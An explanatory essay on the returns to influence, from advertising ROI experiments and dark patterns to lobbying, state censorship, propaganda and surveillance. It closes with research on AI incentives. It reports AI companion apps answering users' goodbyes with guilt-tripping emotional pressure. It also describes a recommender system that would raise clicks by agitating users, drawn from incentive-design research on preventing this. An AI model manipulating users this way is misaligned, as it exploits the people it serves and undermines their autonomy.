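*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. The experiments randomised who was eligible to see the advertisements and measured purchases using the firms' own records. Few advertisers get evidence this good, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide.

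An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), uses a typical campaign to explain the problem. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn an ROI of 25%, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person, which yields 17.5 cents of gross profit. People spend an average of $7 at the retailer during the two-week campaign, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot.

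If N people see the advertisement and another N don't, the expected t-statistic (the size of the effect relative to its margin of error) is

t = √(N/2) × (0.35/75).

With 100,000 people in each group, t is 1.04, and the retailer would fail to detect any effect 74% of the time. With a million in each group, t is 3.30, so the retailer would probably learn that the campaign increased sales. It still wouldn't know if the campaign was worth the money, because the 95% confidence interval for ROI would run from about −49% to about +99%.

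Only three of the 25 real experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish an ROI of 50% from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish an ROI of 10% from 0%. Lewis and Rao also imagine a company that buys a Super Bowl advertisement and shows it to a random half of the audience. Even if the company spends 5% of its revenue on advertising, which is more than most major firms spend, it needs annual revenue of at least $2.08 billion to afford this. But if its gross margin is 50%, it can distinguish an ROI of 5% from 0% only if its revenue is below $1.73 billion, because a bigger company's sales fluctuate too much.

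Most advertisers use the simpler method of comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. This overstates the advertisement's effect because marketers target people who were likely to buy anyway. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 of profit. It breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Suppose also that, without any advertising, 2% of the public would have bought the product, compared with 2.2% of the people the marketer targeted. An advertiser using the simple comparison would credit the advertisement with the difference of 0.2 percentage points, which is 12 times what it needs to break even, even if it persuaded nobody.

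Lewis and Rao quote a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article in which the president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, recommended this kind of comparison and reported a 300% improvement. Experiments on Facebook, reported in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), confirmed that methods that ignore this selection often overstate the effect of advertising by a large margin.

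An advertiser also needs very little influence to break even. An advertisement that persuades one viewer in 6,000 has an M of about 0.00017 on Dahl's measure, which is far from control. An advertiser can profit from influence that no individual customer would notice, as long as it is cheap to apply to millions of people.

Since firms can't measure their returns on advertising precisely, those that advertise unprofitably don't necessarily go out of business or learn to stop. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising. They warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where advertising can change sales by a much larger percentage.

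### What eBay and 288 brands got for their money

When someone searches for "ebay shoes", eBay can pay for a link at the top of the page, though the unpaid results directly below usually include eBay as well. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which eBay stopped buying such links. For searches that included the company's name, the paid links had no measurable short-term benefit, because nearly everyone who would have clicked on one clicked on an unpaid link instead.

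For searches that didn't include eBay's name, the experimenters switched the advertising off in some regions and left it on in others. The links brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought from eBay anyway, so the average return was negative. eBay had been spending tens of millions of dollars on the advertising without knowing this. In a 2013 draft of the study, which Lewis and Rao discuss, the best estimate was an ROI of −68%, with a margin of error wide enough that the advertising might still have been slightly profitable.

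One company may have been unusually careless, so *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimates the effect of television advertising for 288 brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks and beer. The researchers couldn't randomise who saw the advertisements, so they relied on how stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy up to 80% of it well in advance, and the rest depends on which slots are free and cheap in each local market. As a result, one city often gets more advertising than another in a given week for reasons unrelated to local demand. The study compares sales of the same brand in the same stores as the amount of advertising changes, after allowing for prices, seasons and national trends.

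The results are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.1 means that 1% more advertising eventually raises sales by 0.1%. The median brand's elasticity was 0.014, and two thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies reported averages above 0.15. Experiments from the 1980s that sent households different advertisements by cable found about 0.05.

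This difference matters a great deal to a firm deciding how much to spend. Suppose a brand sells S dollars' worth of goods a year with a profit margin m, spends A on advertising, and has an elasticity β. Another 1% of advertising costs 0.01 × A and brings in 0.01 × β × m × S of profit. The firm should therefore stop increasing its spending when

A/S = m × β.

A brand with sales of $100 million and a margin of 30% can justify spending $4.5 million a year on advertising if its advertising elasticity is 0.15, the older estimate, but only $420,000 if it is 0.014, the median estimate. If a manager spends $4.5 million and the true elasticity is 0.014, the last dollar of advertising brings back about 9 cents.

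Real brands did about as badly. Shapiro and colleagues had no data on profit margins, so they tried several plausible ones. Assuming a 30% margin, they found:

| | Median ROI | Brands with a positive ROI |
|---|---|---|
| One week's advertising, with all other weeks unchanged | −88% | 12% |
| The whole advertising schedule, compared with none | −57% | 34% |

The first row is strong evidence that most of these brands spend too much. The second row is less conclusive, because for 58% of the brands the data don't show whether the whole schedule made or lost money, and many could probably profit from a smaller schedule. So the firms may well have an incentive to influence shoppers, but a much weaker one than their budgets suggest.

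Shapiro and colleagues offer several reasons why the overspending persists. Managers may fear for their jobs if someone shows that their campaigns lost money. They may also start out believing the conventional wisdom that advertising works, or rely on studies that don't separate its effects from other influences on sales. Firms are unlikely to have better evidence that their advertising works, since the researchers used the same commercial data that firms use. Firms might also advertise for some purpose other than sales. If some managers like seeing their brand on television, they resemble the bosses in the Zurich experiments who kept authority at a financial loss.

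### Tricks at the point of decision

A company that designs the screen where customers accept or refuse an offer has much more influence over their choice than an advertiser, whose audience is mostly thinking about something else. Designers call a screen design a *dark pattern* if it steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make, for instance by hiding the "no" button.

In 2021 the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published an experiment with a large sample of American adults. Participants answered questions about privacy and were then told that they were about to be enrolled in a data protection plan, which would be free at first and later cost a monthly fee. The plan was fictitious, but participants didn't know this when they decided whether to accept it. Luguri and Strahilevitz varied only how hard it was to decline.

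| Version | What people saw | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Accept" and "Decline" buttons | 11.3% |
| Mild | "Accept" was marked as recommended, and refusing took extra steps and a choice among loaded reasons | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, plus several screens about identity theft, each with a timer that prevented people from skipping it | 41.9% |

Compared with the control group, the aggressive version has an M of about 0.31 and the mild one an M of about 0.15. Both are hundreds of times the influence a cheap advertisement needs to break even. People were about as likely to accept a plan that cost $8.99 a month as one that cost $2.99.

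The aggressive version made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash, and people with less education were more susceptible to it. In a further experiment, hiding the terms in small print and asking confusingly worded questions were among the most effective tricks. This fits the pattern, since people are unlikely to resent a trick they haven't noticed.

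Whether a firm gains from the aggressive version depends on how much business it loses by angering customers. Among 1,000 existing customers, the aggressive version brings in 161 more sign-ups than the mild one. If each sign-up is worth $20, the extra sign-ups are worth $3,220. If an ordinary customer is worth $100 in future business, the firm loses money overall once the aggressive version drives away 33 of the 1,000. A shop that depends on repeat business therefore has a reason to stop at the mild version, unlike a firm that expects never to see its customers again.

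The experiment probably overstates what a firm would gain in practice. The participants were already committed to finishing a survey, and nobody had to enter a card number. Some of those who accepted would presumably have cancelled before the first payment, unless cancelling was hard too.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI character that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so they generally benefit if people stay longer. In a 2025 working paper, the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard Business School examined what happened when users of six popular companion apps said goodbye.

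Companion apps answered more than a third of 1,200 farewells with some form of emotional pressure. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others implied the character would suffer alone, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

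The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults, who were told to say goodbye after chatting with a companion. The pressure increased people's engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, compared with a neutral farewell. Some stayed out of curiosity and others stayed to object, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. People who recognised the replies as manipulative were more inclined to stop using the app for good and to speak badly of it.

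A company that measures only the length of conversations would count all of this as success, including the minutes users spend arguing with the app, but its profit depends on whether they come back the next month. The experiments measured engagement over minutes and asked people about their intentions, so they don't show whether clingy farewells make money. They also can't show whether anyone at the companies chose the tactic, since training a system to keep users talking could have produced it by accident.

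### Advertising inside chatbots

General-purpose chatbots have also begun to carry advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free and cheapest paid versions. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what the chatbot recommends. Its rival Anthropic bought Super Bowl ads to announce that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry advertising.

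WPP Media expects advertising in "generative search", where an AI system composes an answer instead of listing links, to bring in $5.1 billion in 2026, about 0.4% of all advertising revenue. It forecasts more than $100 billion by 2030, which would require revenue to more than double every year. It also expects advertising to be the main way of making consumer AI services affordable. WPP Media belongs to an advertising group, so it has an interest in that outcome. Nobody has yet published a large experiment measuring how much advertisers gain from chatbot advertisements.

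Advertising through a chatbot may bring a better return than television, because a person who asks a chatbot which pushchair to buy is about to spend money and wants advice. But eBay's search advertisements also reached people who were about to buy, and many of them would have bought from eBay anyway. An advertiser would gain more from secretly influencing the advice than from a labelled box beside it, for the same reason that the mild interface trick worked without making people angry. However, the company that runs the chatbot earns its money from users who trust the answers, and it would be putting that trust at risk for a share of the advertiser's gain.

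### Why is there so little money in politics?

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that firms spend surprisingly little to win favours from lawmakers. If those favours are worth billions, firms should be willing to spend billions to get them. Advertisers in the United States spent $256 billion in 2019, according to figures that Shapiro and colleagues cite. Spending on federal lobbying in 2024 was $4.4 billion, less than 2% of that, though Congress decides how to raise and spend trillions.

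A model that Tullock published in 1980 shows why this is puzzling. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A firm that spends x while its rival spends y expects

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

Each firm's best choice is to spend 25 if the other does, so together they spend 50, half the value of the prize. With n firms, the total rises to 100 × (n − 1)/n, which is 90 for ten firms. On this reasoning, firms competing for government favours should together spend most of what the favours are worth.

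Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded in 2003 that campaign contributions buy little influence. Most of the money came from individuals, in fairly small amounts. Most corporate donors gave less than the law allowed, and they would probably have given more if extra contributions brought large returns. The researchers also reviewed about forty studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' wishes. Party, ideology and the wishes of a member's voters explained far more. In the researchers' view, people give to politicians much as they give to charities, because they like taking part and want their side to win.

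Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz reached a very different figure in 2009. They studied a 2004 tax provision that let American companies pay about 5.25% tax, instead of up to 35%, on profits they brought home from abroad. The 93 companies they identified as having lobbied for the provision reported spending $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for every dollar spent.

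These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ansolabehere and colleagues examined campaign contributions and recorded votes, which party leaders and newspapers watch closely. Alexander and colleagues examined lobbying over one technical provision that few voters had heard of, where a member of Congress has much less to lose by doing a favour.

The $220 also isn't a return in Lewis and Rao's sense, because Congress might have passed the tax break without the lobbying. Alexander and colleagues also chose a campaign that had succeeded, so their total leaves out firms that lobbied in vain for other tax breaks. But the $282.7 million spent on lobbying was only about 0.45% of the $62.5 billion saved in tax, so the companies broke even if lobbying raised the chance of the tax break by half a percentage point. A company could therefore reasonably have hired lobbyists even if it expected them to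 make very little difference.

That makes Tullock's puzzle harder to dismiss, since someone should have been willing to spend more. Firms may spend little partly because a favourable law helps every firm in an industry, including those that contributed nothing, so each is tempted to let the others pay. More lobbying may also add little once lawmakers have heard the case. The first million dollars could then be worth a great deal and the next hundred million almost nothing, which would explain why the average return is high even though spending is low.

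Threats may explain some of the rest. A donor who might spend heavily against a lawmaker at the next election can influence the lawmaker's votes without spending the money, just as the employers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model profit from punishments they never carry out. The cryptocurrency industry made such a threat credible in 2024, when its political committees spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had favoured strict regulation, and he lost his seat. Studies that compare contributions with votes would miss this effect, because donors don't need to spend against lawmakers who give way.

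The AI industry also spends money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and it opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Spending on ordinary lobbying was lower. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

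No one has measured the return on this spending. Spending $100 million to fight a law that would cost the industry $10 billion pays off if it makes the law more than one percentage point less likely to pass. But when both sides spend, their efforts partly cancel out. In Tullock's model of a contest between two firms, each has a one-in-two chance of winning, the same as if both had agreed to spend almost nothing.

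### What keeps the returns down

Competing advertisers can be in a similar position. Suppose two soap makers each earn 50, and either can spend 6 on advertising that takes 10 from the other. If only one advertises, it earns 54 and its rival earns 40. If both do, neither gains customers and both earn 44. Each has an incentive to advertise whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither could. This may explain some advertising spending, though apparently not in every market. Shapiro and colleagues found that a rival's advertising hurt some brands and helped others, with a typical effect close to zero.

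Customers resist advertising mostly through indifference. eBay's regular customers already knew where they wanted to shop, so the advertisement had nothing left to change. People resist more actively when they notice that someone is pushing them, as with the aggressive sign-up screens and the clingy farewells. A firm's reputation therefore protects customers best against crude methods, especially when they can easily go elsewhere. It protects them much less against a trick they don't notice or a company they can't avoid.

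Laws can close some of that gap. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. A penalty removes the incentive only if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds the gain. A trick that earns $10 million is still profitable if the firm faces a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million penalty, because the expected penalty is only $5 million.

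Firms can also try to influence the rules they must follow. In 2024, the FTC adopted a rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. Industry groups sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the agency had skipped a required step in its analysis.

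## What do governments gain from controlling information and dissent?

A government can influence people in ways no firm can, because it commands police and soldiers and writes the laws. It also needs more from people than a firm does. Rulers need taxes and often soldiers, as the Russian state did when it bound peasants to the land. They need people to obey ordinary laws without constant policing. Above all, they need to stay in office, because a ruler who loses power also loses the taxes, soldiers and obedience. Controlling information and dissent could help with all of this, but researchers have mostly studied whether it increases support for the ruler or prevents protests.

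### Whose support the ruler needs

How much a ruler gains from influencing people depends on whether he needs their support. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues distinguish two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who leads. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support a leader must have to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is very roughly half of it. In a military dictatorship, the winning coalition may be only a few hundred officers.

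Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on keeping his supporters happy. If he depends on 1,000 people, he can give each of them $100,000. If he depends on 5 million, the same money comes to $20 each, and he does better to spend it on something they can all use, such as a hospital. Members of a small coalition are also more loyal, because they have much more to lose from a change of leader. If a rival needed 1,000 supporters and picked them at random from a selectorate of a million, each of the ruler's current supporters would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. If the rival needed half the selectorate, the chance would be one in two.

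A dictator with 1,000 backers needs the rest of the population to pay their taxes and not revolt, whether or not they like him. It is enough for him if they are afraid, badly informed or busy with something else. An elected leader needs millions of people to turn out and vote for her. Threats work poorly because they vote in secret, so she has more reason than the dictator to influence what they believe.

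Elected governments also have an incentive to control information. A government that expects to lose the next election would gain if voters heard only good news about it. But its opponents can dispute its claims, private newspapers can print what they like, and a court can overrule it. Any power it takes over the press also passes to whoever wins next, though this doesn't deter leaders who don't intend to leave office.

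### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

In Germany, an elected government and then a dictatorship used radio for political ends. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with and without access to radio. When the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, radio carried Nazi propaganda during the campaign for the last competitive election. According to an earlier version of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues' *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, one month of Nazi control of radio undid its entire effect against the party since 1930.

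Radio went on to help the Nazis enrol new party members and, later, incite ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts worked best in places where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low. Controlling radio therefore did not guarantee that the regime could persuade people who weren't already sympathetic.

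In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government in April 1994 and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. By late July, they and their followers had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. The radio station RTLM, which had in effect become the new government's voice, called for the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much difference its broadcasts made.

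Villages within range of RTLM may already have differed from other villages, because RTLM's founders could choose where to put the two transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, after allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. He measured participation in 1,065 villages by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted. Across the country, these courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and more than 430,000 for violence as individuals.

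An increase of one standard deviation in a village's RTLM coverage raised participation in the genocide by 12–13%. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the increase. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM, many of whom lived outside its broadcast range. He estimates that the broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence directly and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages. This spread between villages fits with interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the station and then went out to recruit.

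These estimates rest on imperfect measures. People who could receive a station didn't necessarily listen to it, and only about a third of households owned a radio. Courts may also have prosecuted some innocent people and missed some killers.

The study also can't separate persuasion from coercion. RTLM's broadcasters made clear that Hutus could attack Tutsis and take their property without punishment. They also warned that anyone who refused to kill would count as an accomplice of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. So a listener could have joined in out of hatred, greed or fear. The additional violence also didn't keep the government in power, since Tutsi-led rebels defeated it that July.

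### Censorship that relies on indifference

China's government blocks many foreign websites. Software that gets round the block costs at most about $25 a month, but few people use it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran an experiment with university students in Beijing to find out why. They set aside students who already used such software, gave about two thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best services, and used the rest as a control group.

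Chen and Yang (2018 draft) also encouraged 650 students, out of the 963 with free access, to read foreign news. For two months, these students received newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

Free access alone made almost no difference. Nearly half the students never used the software. Fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Students who received encouragement spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site and kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of these newly exposed students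 paid to continue.

What the students read changed their views. SCCEI reports that exposed students trusted the government 21.3% less than unexposed students did and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. They also expected slower economic growth. But they were no more likely to plan on protesting, so the experiment is better evidence that censorship protects trust than that it prevents revolt.

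The students passed little of this on. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model of how news spreads and found that the government could give many more students free access without most students learning what it wanted to hide. If every student received both free access and encouragement, all of them would become informed.

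The government can therefore keep most people uninformed with a block that is fairly easy to get around, which costs less than a perfect one. Chen and Yang think the government tolerates much of the software for getting around it probably because businesses in China need connections to the rest of the world. The block works only while people underestimate what it keeps from them. The experiment was too small for the government to react to, but the government might well have tightened the block if millions of people had started reading blocked material.

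### Fabricated posts

The Chinese government also posts its own material online. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) examined a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district with about 470,000 inhabitants. The archive contained 43,757 posts that people had written on official instructions. More than 99% came from government offices, and King and colleagues found no sign that the writers received the rumoured fee for each post. These findings differ from the long-held belief among journalists and academics that the government paid people to argue with its critics online under false names.

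About 80% of the posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Hardly any were part of an argument. The posts came in bursts. Immediately after riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, for example, the office reported creating hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that officials wanted to change the subject.

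They estimate that the government produced 448 million such posts across China in 2013. This figure extrapolates from a single district, Zhanggong, and is sensitive to small changes in the method. They put Zhanggong's rate at 0.53 posts per internet user but used 0.73 to calculate the national total. At Zhanggong's rate, the total would be about 328 million.

The same researchers had found earlier that Chinese censors leave much criticism online, including criticism of officials, but remove posts that could bring people together in the streets. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter suggests why removing only those posts might be enough to prevent unrest. Imagine 100 people in a square. The first will riot even if nobody else does, the second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead needs to see two others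 rioting, the riot stops at one person, though the crowd's grievances are practically the same. If a government can keep people from learning who else is ready to act, it can prevent a riot without persuading anyone that life is good.

However, King and colleagues could not measure how well the distraction worked. Their evidence shows how often officials tried to influence the public and what they probably hoped to achieve. Like the advertisers who overspent on television, the officials may have misjudged the benefit. Local offices may also have cared mainly about filling their quota of posts.

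### Facial recognition and protest

The evidence of results is better for surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought in each prefecture, an administrative area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police and other security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

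It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people protest too. The researchers identified the weather associated with more unrest, then tested whether it had a smaller effect on unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

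A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. Facial-recognition AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect some places being richer or better run. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest either, presumably because people still had to identify the faces themselves.

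The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI wasn't random, so places with more of it could have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. They also counted events rather than opinions, and people who stay at home because a camera might recognise them may be just as angry as before.

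The government may also have gained a stronger technology industry. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, AI firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for private customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. If this holds more widely, a government can recover part of the cost of surveillance through this growth.

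Newer AI systems can do some of the reading and writing that officials in Zhanggong did by hand. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of about 133,000 pieces of text compiled for a language model that flagged politically sensitive material in Chinese. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. The leak didn't reveal who had built the system or whether anyone was using it, but if a state agency was behind it, the agency may have wanted to catch the kind of grievance that human censors used to let through.

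Also in 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues published *Generative Propaganda*, a study of a website with links to Russia that had started writing its articles with a language model. The site then published more articles on a wider range of topics, and Americans in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The technology thus made propaganda cheaper to produce, but the study doesn't show how much the Russian state gained, because it didn't measure whether the articles changed how anyone voted.

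### What frightened people hide

The more harshly a ruler punishes disloyalty, the more carefully disloyal people pretend to be loyal, so he can't tell how much support he has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose 100 of a ruler's 1,000 officers would back a coup. If the only penalty for criticism is a lost promotion, 60 of the 100 might grumble openly, and the ruler can watch them. The other 40 are hidden among 940 silent officers, about 4% of whom are therefore dangerous. If the ruler has critics shot, nobody grumbles, and 10% of the silent officers are dangerous. Fear may discourage some of the 100 from joining a coup, but the ruler has less idea whom to watch. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore also buy loyalty, by paying important supporters more than they could get under anyone else.

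Rulers can also deal with the problem by tolerating some criticism. King and colleagues note that complaints about local officials help China's central government judge how well those officials are doing, which gives it a reason not to drown out the complaints with false praise. Surveillance solves only part of the problem, because a camera can record who attended a protest but can't show which of the people cheering at a ruler's parade would desert him. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of concealment to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the governments that fell.

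How much people conceal varies with the question and the country. Chen and Yang tested this by asking half of their Beijing students directly about trust in the central government. The other half saw a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The difference between this group's average number and that of people who saw the list without the sensitive statement gives the share who agree with it. If the averages were 2.7 and 2.0, for example, about 70% would agree. By this method, 69.7% of the students did not trust the central government, compared with 68.9% when asked directly. So these students hid very little, at least from researchers who promised confidentiality, though they might have answered an official differently.

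Visible repression can also provoke people. When some of Chen and Yang's students realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, they spent more time reading it. Chen and Yang also cite a study which found that after the government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many people got software to reach it again, then used that software to visit other blocked sites for the first time. These people already wanted Instagram, whereas most people in China had never developed an interest in foreign news.

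Violence can have a similar effect on a larger scale. In November 2013, riot police in Kyiv beat students at a small protest camp. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated over the following days, and the president fled the country three months later. A ruler has to weigh this risk even if most crackdowns succeed. Suppose a protest has a 2% chance of bringing him down if he ignores it. A crackdown has a 90% chance of ending the protest and a 10% chance of setting off a revolt, which would then have a 30% chance of removing him. His risk from the crackdown is 3%, so he is safer ignoring the protest.

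### Do rulers choose the cheaper means?

If rulers control people to stay in power, we would expect them to use less violence when it becomes more damaging to them than manipulation. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many have done so. In their theory, a modern autocrat survives by convincing the public that he is competent, which he does by censoring bad news and buying the silence of the educated minority who know otherwise. Open violence would undermine that image, because a competent leader shouldn't need it. Guriev and Treisman think that education and international ties have made terror more damaging to the rulers who use it.

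Their data fit this explanation. Autocrats who took power in the 2000s were generally responsible for fewer political killings and held fewer political prisoners than those who took power in the 1970s and 1980s. The later group also sounded more like elected leaders in their speeches, talking more about economic performance and less about enemies. Rulers who valued domination for its own sake would have had less reason to make this change.

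This is only indirect evidence that rulers weigh the drawbacks of terror against those of manipulation, because nobody has measured either. Political killings may have fallen for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War. Killings can also be rare because people still believe the threat. And some rulers have gone back to open repression. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia's government imprisoned people for criticising the war and shut down much of the remaining independent press. This is consistent with Guriev and Treisman's reasoning, since manipulation presumably becomes harder when a government has to explain a damaging war. But their theory can explain moves both toward and away from open repression, so it can't predict much without an independent measure of those drawbacks.

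Rulers can sometimes use both manipulation and terror. In Rwanda and Nazi Germany, propaganda helped the government recruit people to carry out violence or inform on their neighbours. Manipulation replaces terror only where the ruler mainly wants people to stay quiet.

Using hiring records, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments that bought facial-recognition AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than street patrols. Officials were apparently replacing some police with machines, as a factory owner replaces workers when equipment gets cheaper.

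## Can training teach an AI system to influence its users?

The officials in Zhanggong who posted cheerful slogans after riots were deliberately trying to change what people talked about. The developers of an AI system may not want to influence anyone, but they generally train the system to raise a score. When that score depends on what people click or praise, the system may be able to raise it by changing those people, even if no one plans or notices this.

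### Finding an incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for such incentives before training starts. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, a chart with one node for the system's decision, one for its score, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the system has that information when it decides.

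In one example, a system chooses posts to show a user, and its score is the number of clicks. In a diagram of this example, an arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on some posts more than others. Another arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The system can therefore affect its score by changing the user's opinions.

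Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose mild posts leave the user calm and inflammatory posts leave the user agitated. The table gives the clicks per 100 posts for every combination of post type and user mood, including the two that would not normally occur.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild posts | 30 | 25 |
| Inflammatory posts | 20 | 50 |

The system gets 30 clicks from mild posts and 50 from inflammatory ones, so it does best by showing inflammatory ones. If it showed the inflammatory posts but the user stayed as calm as the mild posts would have left them, it would get only 20 clicks. A calm user clicks on inflammatory posts less than on mild ones, so the inflammatory posts' whole advantage comes from agitating the user.

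Everitt and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Let U be the score and X the variable in question, such as the user's opinions. Let U_{X_d} be the score the system would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, with everything else as before. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

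E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the system knows when it decides. In the example, X is the user's mood, d is showing mild posts, and the two sides are 20 and 50.

They also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. For example, the system would also benefit if the user had been irritable before opening the app, but no arrow leads from its posts to the user's past, so it has no incentive to control that earlier mood.

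A designer can apply the test before having any numbers, but without numbers the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. It would have the same arrows if the system gained only one click by agitating people. The definition also isn't limited to harmful incentives. If inflammatory posts brought 20 clicks whatever the user's mood, the system would show mild posts and gain 5 clicks by keeping the user calm.

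### Paying for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing how the system is scored. A separate model predicts how often the user, with their original opinions, would click on each post, and the system's score is the number of predicted clicks. In the example, the model predicts that a calm user would click 30 times on mild posts and 20 times on inflammatory ones, so the system shows mild posts. It could still agitate the user, but this would no longer raise its score. In the diagram, the path from the posts through the user's opinions no longer reaches the score.

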